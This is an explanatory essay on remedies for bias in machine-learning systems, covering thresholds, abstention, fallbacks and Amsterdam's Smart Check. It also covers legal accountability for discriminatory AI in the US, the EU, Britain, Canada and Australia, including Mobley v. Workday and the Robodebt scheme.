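A gap between two groups can close because the worse-served group does better or the better-served group does worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call it "levelling down" when the better-served group does worse and nobody benefits.

Suppose a screening program serves two groups, each with 1,000 people who have cancer. It detects 900 cancers in group A and 700 in group B. The hospital changes the program's least certain predictions for group B until the program detects 800 cancers there, and accepts the extra false alarms. The number of missed cancers across both groups falls from 400 to 300. If the hospital cannot accept any more false alarms, it can close the remaining gap only by detecting fewer cancers in group A. With 800 detected in each group, the program again misses 400 cancers.

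Methods that enforce equality between groups can lower detection in the better-served group, which no hospital would choose deliberately. These methods usually also try to preserve overall accuracy, and changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least. Both groups have such predictions, so the solution that best preserves accuracy raises detection in one group and lowers it in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and the better-served group lost performance in both. They also cite a study of image recognition in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering the average detection rate for every group.

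If a report gives only the gap between groups, detection rates of 90% and 90% look the same as 50% and 50%. Such a report would also count against the program that helped doctors diagnose skin disease on both light and dark skin, because the program helped some doctors more with light skin.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum for every group instead, such as detecting at least 80% of cancers. In the example, the hospital meets that minimum after the first step and has no reason to take the second. This approach usually causes more false alarms, and somebody has to decide how many are acceptable.

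Their objection does not apply when one patient's loss makes another's gain possible. If a hospital has a fixed number of places for extra care, for example, it can give one to a sicker patient only by taking it from a healthier one.

### Moving the threshold

Changing a threshold takes little work because it needs no retraining. Suppose a program scores X-rays, the scores of healthy and sick patients each follow a bell curve, and sick patients score two standard deviations higher on average. With a threshold halfway between the two averages in group A, the program misses 16% of that group's sick patients and raises false alarms for 16% of its healthy ones. If all scores in group B are half a standard deviation higher than in group A, the program misses only 7% of the sick at the same threshold but raises false alarms for 31% of the healthy.

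With the threshold raised by half a standard deviation, the program misses 16% of the sick and wrongly flags 16% of the healthy in group B, but it misses 31% of the sick in group A. Separate thresholds would hold both error rates at 16% in each group, which no single threshold can do. The heart X-ray model that Bissoto and colleagues tested had a similar problem with Black and white patients.

Separate thresholds help less if the program is worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in one group. If sick patients in that group score only one standard deviation higher on average than healthy ones, a threshold halfway between the two averages misses 31% of sick patients and wrongly flags 31% of healthy ones. Moving the threshold would reduce one error but increase the other.

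As with face recognition, using a separate threshold for each group requires the software to know each person's group when it makes the decision. People may not want to disclose their group, or may belong to several. There are also few test cases for setting a small group's threshold. Raising a single threshold for everyone avoids these problems, but British police forces objected when it gave them fewer face recognition leads.

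In Britain, an organisation could face a discrimination claim whether it uses a single threshold for everyone or a separate one for each group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the Equality Act, treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as race or sex is direct discrimination, and that good motives are no defence, apart from narrow exceptions. A patient who would have got a scan under the other group's threshold might therefore have a claim. But a single threshold that disadvantages one group may be indirect discrimination, which the law allows only if the threshold is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The paper lists separate thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives that an organisation should consider.

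### Letting the software decline to answer

When its confidence is low, software can also pass the case to a person instead of answering. This works well if low confidence is a good sign of a mistake, but for badly served groups it often isn't.

Suppose a program handles 100 cases from each of two groups, a majority and a minority. In the majority, it gets 90 right and is unsure only about its 10 mistakes, so declining those cases raises its accuracy from 90% to 100%. In the minority, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and it is unsure about 30 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. If it declines those 40 cases, it gets 30 of the remaining 60 right, and its accuracy falls from 60% to 50%.

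In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real models. When a program that compared sentences declined to answer half of all cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On the hair task, accuracy for the worst group fell as the program declined more cases. The worst groups had an unusually large share of high-confidence mistakes.

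One of their datasets shows why this could be dangerous. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then confidently clears patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed. When the researchers used models trained for the worst-served group, declining to predict in some cases improved accuracy for every group, but that training again requires group labels.

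People may also get a worse service when the software declines to decide their cases. Sargeant and colleagues point out that loan applicants from under-represented groups are more likely to get uncertain predictions, and then wait longer and depend on the judgement of individual loan officers. Research they cite found that most decisions by lenders to overrule a model were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged, although a few lenders did better than the model.

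Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the lender every prediction and mark the uncertain ones with a warning. This keeps everyone in the same process, but it could backfire if lenders treat the warning as a reason to refuse. Whether it improves decisions is still uncertain.

The way software selects cases can affect the reviewer. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of choosing which chest X-rays to pass to a reviewer. When the software kept 90% of all cases, it passed on 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung, the rare diagnosis in the training data.

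In a second experiment, 226 people each labeled 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. They correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. The researchers suspect that after a long run of identical answers, people begin to doubt themselves and switch answers. The participants were not experts and got no feedback, so radiologists might behave differently.

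Reviewers' time is also limited. If software passes 10% of 10,000 scans to a radiologist who needs five minutes for each, the reviews take about 83 hours. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that standard fairness tests for medical imaging leave out both human reviewers and the limits on their workload.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried several of these safeguards together. Its caseworkers review each application for welfare benefits and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). From 2019, the city developed a program called Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate, hoping to investigate fewer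 people and find more errors.

The designers chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte. According to *Researchworthiness*, the program's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate it and a third would make the final decision.

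The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes people on benefits. Its members persuaded the designers to drop age and use fewer facts, but still opposed the project. In March 2022, they wrote that the city should stop because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and the experiment affected people's fundamental rights, but the city continued.

The model had learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the program, found two weaknesses in this data. The labels depended on subjective judgement, as the city admitted. Also, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

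The city tested for bias by measuring what share of all applicants in each group the model wrongly flagged. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often.

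By another measure, the model treated Dutch citizens worse. Of the people it flagged, 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly. The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The designers then changed how much each training example counted. Among applicants worth investigating, they gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. They did the reverse among applicants not worth investigating. This removed most of the nationality gap on past applications, but the model became less fair to full-time parents.

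The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in mid-2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding errors. Its bias also reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which is plausible because suspicious cases were so common in the training data. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer people, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction. Part of the change may have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of everyone, as the first version did, a 22% gap between men and women would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

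The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Ending the failed program protected applicants from it but did not make the process fair. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions were biased against women and Dutch citizens, according to its own analysis. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

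### Fallbacks and designing with the people affected

A fallback can help someone whom no dataset covers, because it does not depend on the software recognising them. Suppose the pedestrian light normally lasts 10 seconds, but anyone can press a button to get 20. If people cross one at a time and the 5% who need longer press the button, the light lasts 10.5 seconds on average. The fixed light had the same average but was too short for every slow walker, whereas now everybody gets across. The button works equally well for someone with a heart condition that no camera could detect.

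Some people may be unable to reach the button, and others will press it without needing to. Tuning a speech recogniser to one person's voice is a similar remedy, because it lets the user supply what the training data lacked.

Identity checks need staff to help people when the scanner fails. Suppose a million people collect rations each month and the scanner fails for 2% of them. If staff take ten minutes to check another document for each person, the 20,000 checks take about 3,300 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 21 people.

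Manual fallbacks also make fraud somewhat easier. If 20,000 people used the fallback and one in 100 were an impostor, 200 rations would go to the wrong people. Abolishing the fallback to prevent this would turn away the other 19,800, who are entitled to food. The operator can instead inspect a random sample of the manual approvals. Andhra Pradesh allowed manual overrides and still reduced leakage.

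Lenders who overrule credit models have a poor record, but that is weak evidence against fallbacks of this kind. A lender has to predict whether someone will repay a loan, while a ration dealer only has to check whether a document belongs to the person holding it. Fallbacks for loan or job applications require more judgement, so they leave more room for prejudice.

Managers can undermine a manual fallback by judging staff on how many cases the machine completes, as supervisors did at India's nutrition centres. Each manual approval then counts against the worker who gives it. A better target is the share of entitled people who receive the service by any method, though that is harder to measure.

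People who use a service often know in advance where it will fail them. Consulting them takes time and money, and it achieves little if they cannot stop a project. Amsterdam's council, a 15-member committee, objected two months before the city found bias in the first model, so the city would have spent less if it had listened. Fifteen people cannot speak for all of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, but they can question a system's purpose, which a bias test does not assess. Some members wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and paperwork instead. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

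### Choosing a remedy

Ceccon and colleagues propose that developers first measure under-representation, label bias and proxies in their data, so that they can match the remedy to the cause. Their "data bias profile" is still a proof of concept. In Amsterdam, such a check might have drawn attention to the subjective labels, which reweighting by nationality could not make reliable.

| Cause of the failure | Remedy | Main cost |
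|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a language, a type of scanner or a way of moving | Collect more of them | Recruitment, and privacy risks for unusual people |
| A clue that works for most people but misleads the model about a known group | Train for the worst-served group | Group labels and some average accuracy |
| Wrong labels, or labels that record the wrong thing | Correct them or predict something else | Expert time |
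| Scores that are too high or too low for one group | Change the threshold | More errors of the other kind, or legal risk if groups have separate thresholds |
| Too little information about each person | Measure something new | Equipment and more personal data |
| Hard cases that the software can recognise as hard | Let it decline to answer | Reviewers' time and delays for the people affected |
| An out-of-date record | Update it, with a fallback in the meantime | Staff time and repeat visits |
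| A person unlike anyone in the data | Provide a fallback, designed with people it must serve | Staff time and some fraud |

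## Who answers for the harm?

Several organisations are usually involved in building and deploying an AI system. One collects the data, another trains a model on it, a vendor builds the model into a product, and an employer or public body buys the product for its staff. Each controls a different part of the process, so when the system fails someone, each can argue that the mistake happened elsewhere.

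| Who | What they control | What they can say when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data collector | Who is in the data and how workers label it | The developer used the data for something it was never meant for |
| Model developer | Training and testing | The vendor put the model to a use nobody had tested |
| Vendor | The product and its default threshold | The customer chose the settings and made the final decision |
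| Deploying body | Whether to buy it, staff training and the fallback | The vendor would not reveal how the software works |
| Front-line worker | Whether to act on the result | The rules, or the screen, left no choice |

Google has said that those who build apps with ML Kit, the toolkit found in India's food ration app, are responsible for them. This can be fair, since Google cannot test every app that uses the toolkit. But if each organisation checks only its own part, nobody tests the whole system on the people it is most likely to fail.

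Companies can also settle in advance, by contract, who carries the risk. From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, one vendor expressly declined in its contract to guarantee that the software was accurate, and Rite Aid did not test its accuracy. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for one suspect in over 130 stores across the country.

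The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that after such matches, staff confronted customers, banned some of them and searched an 11-year-old girl. The company had put the cameras mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, and the FTC noted more false positives in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. Poor photographs and poor staff training added to the errors.

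In December 2023, the FTC announced a five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of face recognition for surveillance and required the company to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. Rite Aid disputed the allegations. The order gave the customers no money and did not cover the vendors. Rite Aid later went bankrupt and closed its last stores in October 2025, so the ban protects few people now.

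### Proving a pattern

Someone who sues for discrimination has to connect her treatment to a legally protected characteristic, such as race, age or disability. This is hard if she doesn't know that software was involved. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys in which more than 80% of American employers used AI tools in hiring. It reports few lawsuits, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing about the software and partly to the complexity of suing over it.

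Most of the failures in this field fall under indirect discrimination, which American law calls disparate impact. The evidence is usually statistical, so harm to large groups is easier to prove.

Suppose hiring software rejects 90% of all applicants and every applicant who uses a screen reader. If ten applicants use one, an unbiased program would also reject all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10). The pattern would reach the usual 5% level of significance only with 29 such applicants. Few employers have that many, and even fewer record which applicants use screen readers. Someone as unusual as Treviranus's friend can't be tested for this way, because there is no group to count.

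A long series of rejections is only partial evidence that hiring software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black disabled man in his forties, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from the American company Workday and got none of them. If the decisions were independent, the chance of 100 rejections would be about 1 in 38,000 if each employer normally rejected 90% of applicants, but 13% if each rejected 98%. The decisions aren't independent, though, because every employer receives the same work history. Mobley would need to be compared with similarly qualified applicants, and Workday and its customers hold the data for that.

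An applicant can bring a disability claim without group statistics, because the Americans with Disabilities Act covers tests that screen out even one disabled person, unless the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant must still explain how the test screened her out. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed a claim from a cancer survivor with asthma, a second plaintiff in Mobley's case, because it included "no factual allegations" about how the software discriminated on the basis of physical disability (HR Dive, 2026).

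The plaintiffs amended the claim to say that the software used gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment, which are all common among people with certain illnesses. The judge let the claim proceed in June 2026. At this stage, the plaintiffs needed only a plausible account of these proxies, but to win they will have to show that the software used them.

### Suing the vendor

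*Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023, matters most for the question of who can be sued when Workday supplies the software and other companies do the hiring. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But Workday could count as an "agent" of the employers if they had handed over their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. An applicant can then sue the vendor instead of suing 100 employers separately.

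In May 2025, the judge allowed people aged 40 and over to bring their age claims together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the test for allowing this a "low bar". Workday speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. According to Katsha's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026), the judge answered that allegedly widespread discrimination is no reason to keep applicants from hearing about the case. She considered the applicants alike in the way that mattered because all had allegedly competed "on unequal footing" as a result of the same recommendations.

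The June 2026 ruling expanded Workday's potential liability. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs outside it. The judge disagreed because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters.

Workday denies the claims. It says its tools do not make hiring decisions and look only at qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability". But withholding those traits may not prevent discrimination, because other data can act as a proxy for them. When Ceccon and colleagues withheld such traits from their models, the remaining data often revealed them. This does not show that Workday's software used proxies, and the court has not yet decided whether it discriminated against anyone.

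Private lawsuits have become more important because the federal government has largely withdrawn from such cases. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had backed Mobley, then decided that by the end of September it would close complaints based on disparate impact alone. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Applicants can still sue because Congress wrote the principle into employment law in 1991, but they have to pay for their own lawyers and statisticians.

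Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, even if they didn't intend it. A Texas law that took effect the same month prohibits AI discrimination only when it is intentional, and disparate impact alone does not prove intent. HR Dive reported in March 2026 that a Colorado law requiring "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination was due to take effect at the end of June, after an earlier postponement.

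New York City has required annual bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. The audits compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by disability. Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This exception avoids unreliable statistics, but it means a program could reject every member of a small ethnic group and still have a clean audit.

### Europe's "sufficiently representative" data

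The European Union's AI Act aims to prevent such failures rather than relying on lawsuits afterwards. It puts stricter rules on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, exams, policing and public benefits, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data for these systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also check the data for biases and gaps.

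Besides addressing who is missing from the data, the article requires developers to use suitable labelling practices and examine their assumptions about what the data measures. That would apply to a program like the American one that used the cost of care to stand in for illness, even if its records included every patient.

But the Act does not define "sufficiently", and Ceccon and colleagues note that it also leaves open how much bias detection and correction is enough. Technical standards were supposed to fill in these details. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

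In Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026), Philippa Duell-Piening, a scholar of disability and human rights, concludes that no amount of effort may make data representative of some disabled people. Her reasons are much the same as Treviranus's. She warns that a legal demand for representative data may push organisations to extract personal information from people who need a service and cannot refuse. She argues that this collection is hard to call necessary if more data would not fix the bias.

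The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are the missing standards, the slow appointment of national authorities and the risk of much higher costs.

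Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a company has lawfully put even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The original Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for existing systems meant for public authorities. A private employer could therefore keep using hiring software released in 2027 for years, and the vendor would have a reason not to redesign it.

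The same regulation makes bias checks easier by allowing more organisations to process sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They can do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also keep the sensitive data secure, give no other party access to it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The National Law Review reports that European data protection bodies had asked for narrow limits.

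Developers of high-risk systems must already look for bias, but the new permission doesn't require anyone else to do so. An employer that would rather not know whether its software disadvantages disabled applicants can choose not to use the permission. The ban on sharing the data also seems to make it harder for an outside auditor to do the check, although outsiders have so far published the more detailed tests.

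The regulation also applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But the provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could say this in its terms of use and leave its customers without the information.

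### When a product injures someone

People physically injured by an AI product will soon have a stronger claim. The European Union (2024) revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the new rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules unless they are substantially modified.

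The injured person must prove three things: the damage, a defect in the product, and that the defect caused the damage. She need not prove that anybody was careless. The directive also helps with the evidence:

- If the company fails to disclose evidence that it is required to, the court presumes a defect.
- If the product broke mandatory safety rules, the court also presumes a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof too difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its role in the damage, was likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works.

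If an automated car hits a wheelchair user because its pedestrian detector is faulty, the victim could claim from the carmaker, the detector's maker, or both, so neither could avoid liability by blaming the other. A warning in the manual that the car may miss some wheelchair users would not be enough for the law to treat a defective car as safe.

The definition of a defect makes it harder for an unusual person to bring a claim, because it depends on the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Companies must allow for foreseeable behaviour, including that of groups such as children. A carmaker might argue that nobody could foresee a person pushing her wheelchair backwards across a road, but that would be harder to sustain because Treviranus has been describing this behaviour in public for years.

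The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover discrimination alone, so it would not help a deaf applicant whom an automated interview had wrongly rejected. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which, according to EUbusiness, would have made it easier to sue over any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination. The Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025. Victims of discrimination can still use national equality laws, but without the help in getting evidence that the proposed directive would have given them.

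### Britain's equality duty

Britain has no general AI law. Its most important ruling in this area applied the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the case against South Wales Police over live face recognition cameras that he believed had scanned him while he was shopping in Cardiff in 2017 and at a protest in 2018.

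In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. It found that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where to put the cameras, and that the force had not properly assessed the effects on privacy. It also found that the force had failed in its equality duty, because it had never checked, either itself or through an independent test, whether the software was biased by race or sex.

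The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data, calling it commercially confidential. The court thought this might be understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their duty. A public body in Britain therefore cannot use a vendor's secrecy as a defence. Bridges did not have to prove a pattern of errors, and he won even though the court had no evidence that the software was biased. He obtained a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, but no compensation.

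British police then had live face recognition software tested. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* reports that the National Physical Laboratory examined it in 2023 and that the Metropolitan Police said the results showed no significant bias, a reading that others dispute. Shaun Thompson unsuccessfully challenged the force's use of live face recognition cameras, mainly over its freedom to choose where to use them.

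The duty only requires a public body to find out about discrimination and take it into account, not to achieve equal results. So a court might conclude that police chiefs gave the matter due regard when they raised the national database's threshold and then lowered it again, even though the bias remained.

The ICO said on 5 December 2025 that it had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. It called this "disappointing", asked for urgent clarity, and announced no penalty. The elected commissioners who oversee police forces also complained that people had known of the failures without telling the communities affected, and said that policing could not be left to assess its own work.

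The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened one protection by letting organisations make important decisions entirely by software in more situations than before, though stricter limits remain when they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them contest it, and let them get a human to intervene. These rights only help people who can see that the decision is wrong, and a rejected applicant may assume that she lost to someone better.

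### Canada's standard

Canada's 2025 standard on accessible and equitable AI gives disabled people more specific protection than any of these laws. It calls for separate results for disabled people, a public registry of harms, and alternatives to an AI decision. It also calls for disabled people to help design and oversee systems. Treviranus chaired the committee that wrote the standard, which reflects her view that data alone will not protect outliers.

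The standard is voluntary unless the government makes it part of a regulation. Canada's proposed AI law, which would have set binding rules for some systems, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. A person harmed by an organisation therefore cannot sue it just for ignoring the standard, though a lawyer might cite the standard as evidence of good practice.

### What victims have received

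The largest payments have followed government failures that harmed many thousands of people in the same way. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights, a fixed rule that was not learned from training data.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the rule assigns A$1,000 of income to every fortnight, and she appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. She then has to find old payslips to prove the calculation wrong. The rule works for people with a steady wage, but welfare recipients often have irregular work.

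The government conceded in 2019 that debts calculated in this way were unlawful. It had demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 430,000 people and collected about A$750 million. Under a court settlement, it gave refunds, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, or roughly A$280 each if split equally among 400,000 people. After a public inquiry revealed more about what officials had known, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A separate investigation found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct.

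The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal involved a program that learned from past cases. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority used it to choose which applications to check, with one risk factor being whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Officials who reviewed a high-risk application were not told why the program had picked it.

The law made the consequences much worse. Parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the entire benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, and the highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. Even an unbiased program would have ruined families under this rule, but the program's bias helped determine which ones. The government resigned in January 2021. About 40,000 recognised victims are entitled to at least €30,000 each, though many have waited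 years for a full settlement. The data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million, but that money stayed within the state.

People have less leverage when a system fails them individually. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in England, lost access to his account in 2021 after the company reported "continued mismatches" between the selfies he took to log in and his stored photograph. Uber's checks used Microsoft software. He brought a discrimination claim, supported by his union and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that enforces equality law.

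Manjang received a settlement of undisclosed size in March 2024, before a full hearing, which spared him more years of litigation. Uber said that its checks included human review and that automated face verification was not the reason for what it called his temporary loss of access. Because he settled, no tribunal decided whether the software worked worse on Black faces or whether Uber or Microsoft should have tested for that, so the next courier with a similar claim has no ruling to rely on.

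### Whether testing should be compulsory

Compensation comes only after the harm, so many advocates want a duty to test systems, before anyone uses them, on the people they are most likely to fail. The Federation of American Scientists recommends audits of data and results, strict rules for how operators use face recognition, and limits on its use where possible harm outweighs the benefit. It considers a human check insufficient because software is often more accurate than people and makes its mistakes on cases that people also find hard.

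Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for the return of the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a law that also covers testing and development. She compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discussed the gaps left by the proposal's withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain.

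Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament who led its work on the 2026 amendments, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. That is a reasonable argument for seeing whether the existing rules work before adding more. It is a less persuasive answer to people harmed now, because the rules on representative data do not yet apply and the Act does not provide compensation.

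Testing also costs money. A company needs about 300 wheelchair users to show that its error rate for them is below 1%. Paying each of them £100 would cost £30,000, and testing ten groups of that size would cost £300,000 before staff and equipment. A supplier of national police software could easily afford this, but a start-up with one product might not be able to. A rule that only large companies can meet would leave customers with fewer products to choose from.

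The strongest objection to compulsory testing is that it delays benefits to other people. Face recognition has helped police in New Delhi identify almost 3,000 missing children, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If driverless cars would cut a city's injury crashes from 1,000 a year to 180, a reduction like the one Waymo reports, delaying them six months for extra tests would mean about 410 more crashes. That is probably far more than the tests would prevent among wheelchair users.

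That calculation assumes that the tests begin when the cars are otherwise ready. A developer that recruits wheelchair users at the start, or tests on a closed track while the first cars carry passengers elsewhere, may cause little or no delay. The benefits also differ greatly between systems. Delaying driverless cars may lead to more deaths, but Jharkhand's ration scanners did not reduce corruption on their own, so waiting to link every household's card first would have done the majority very little harm.
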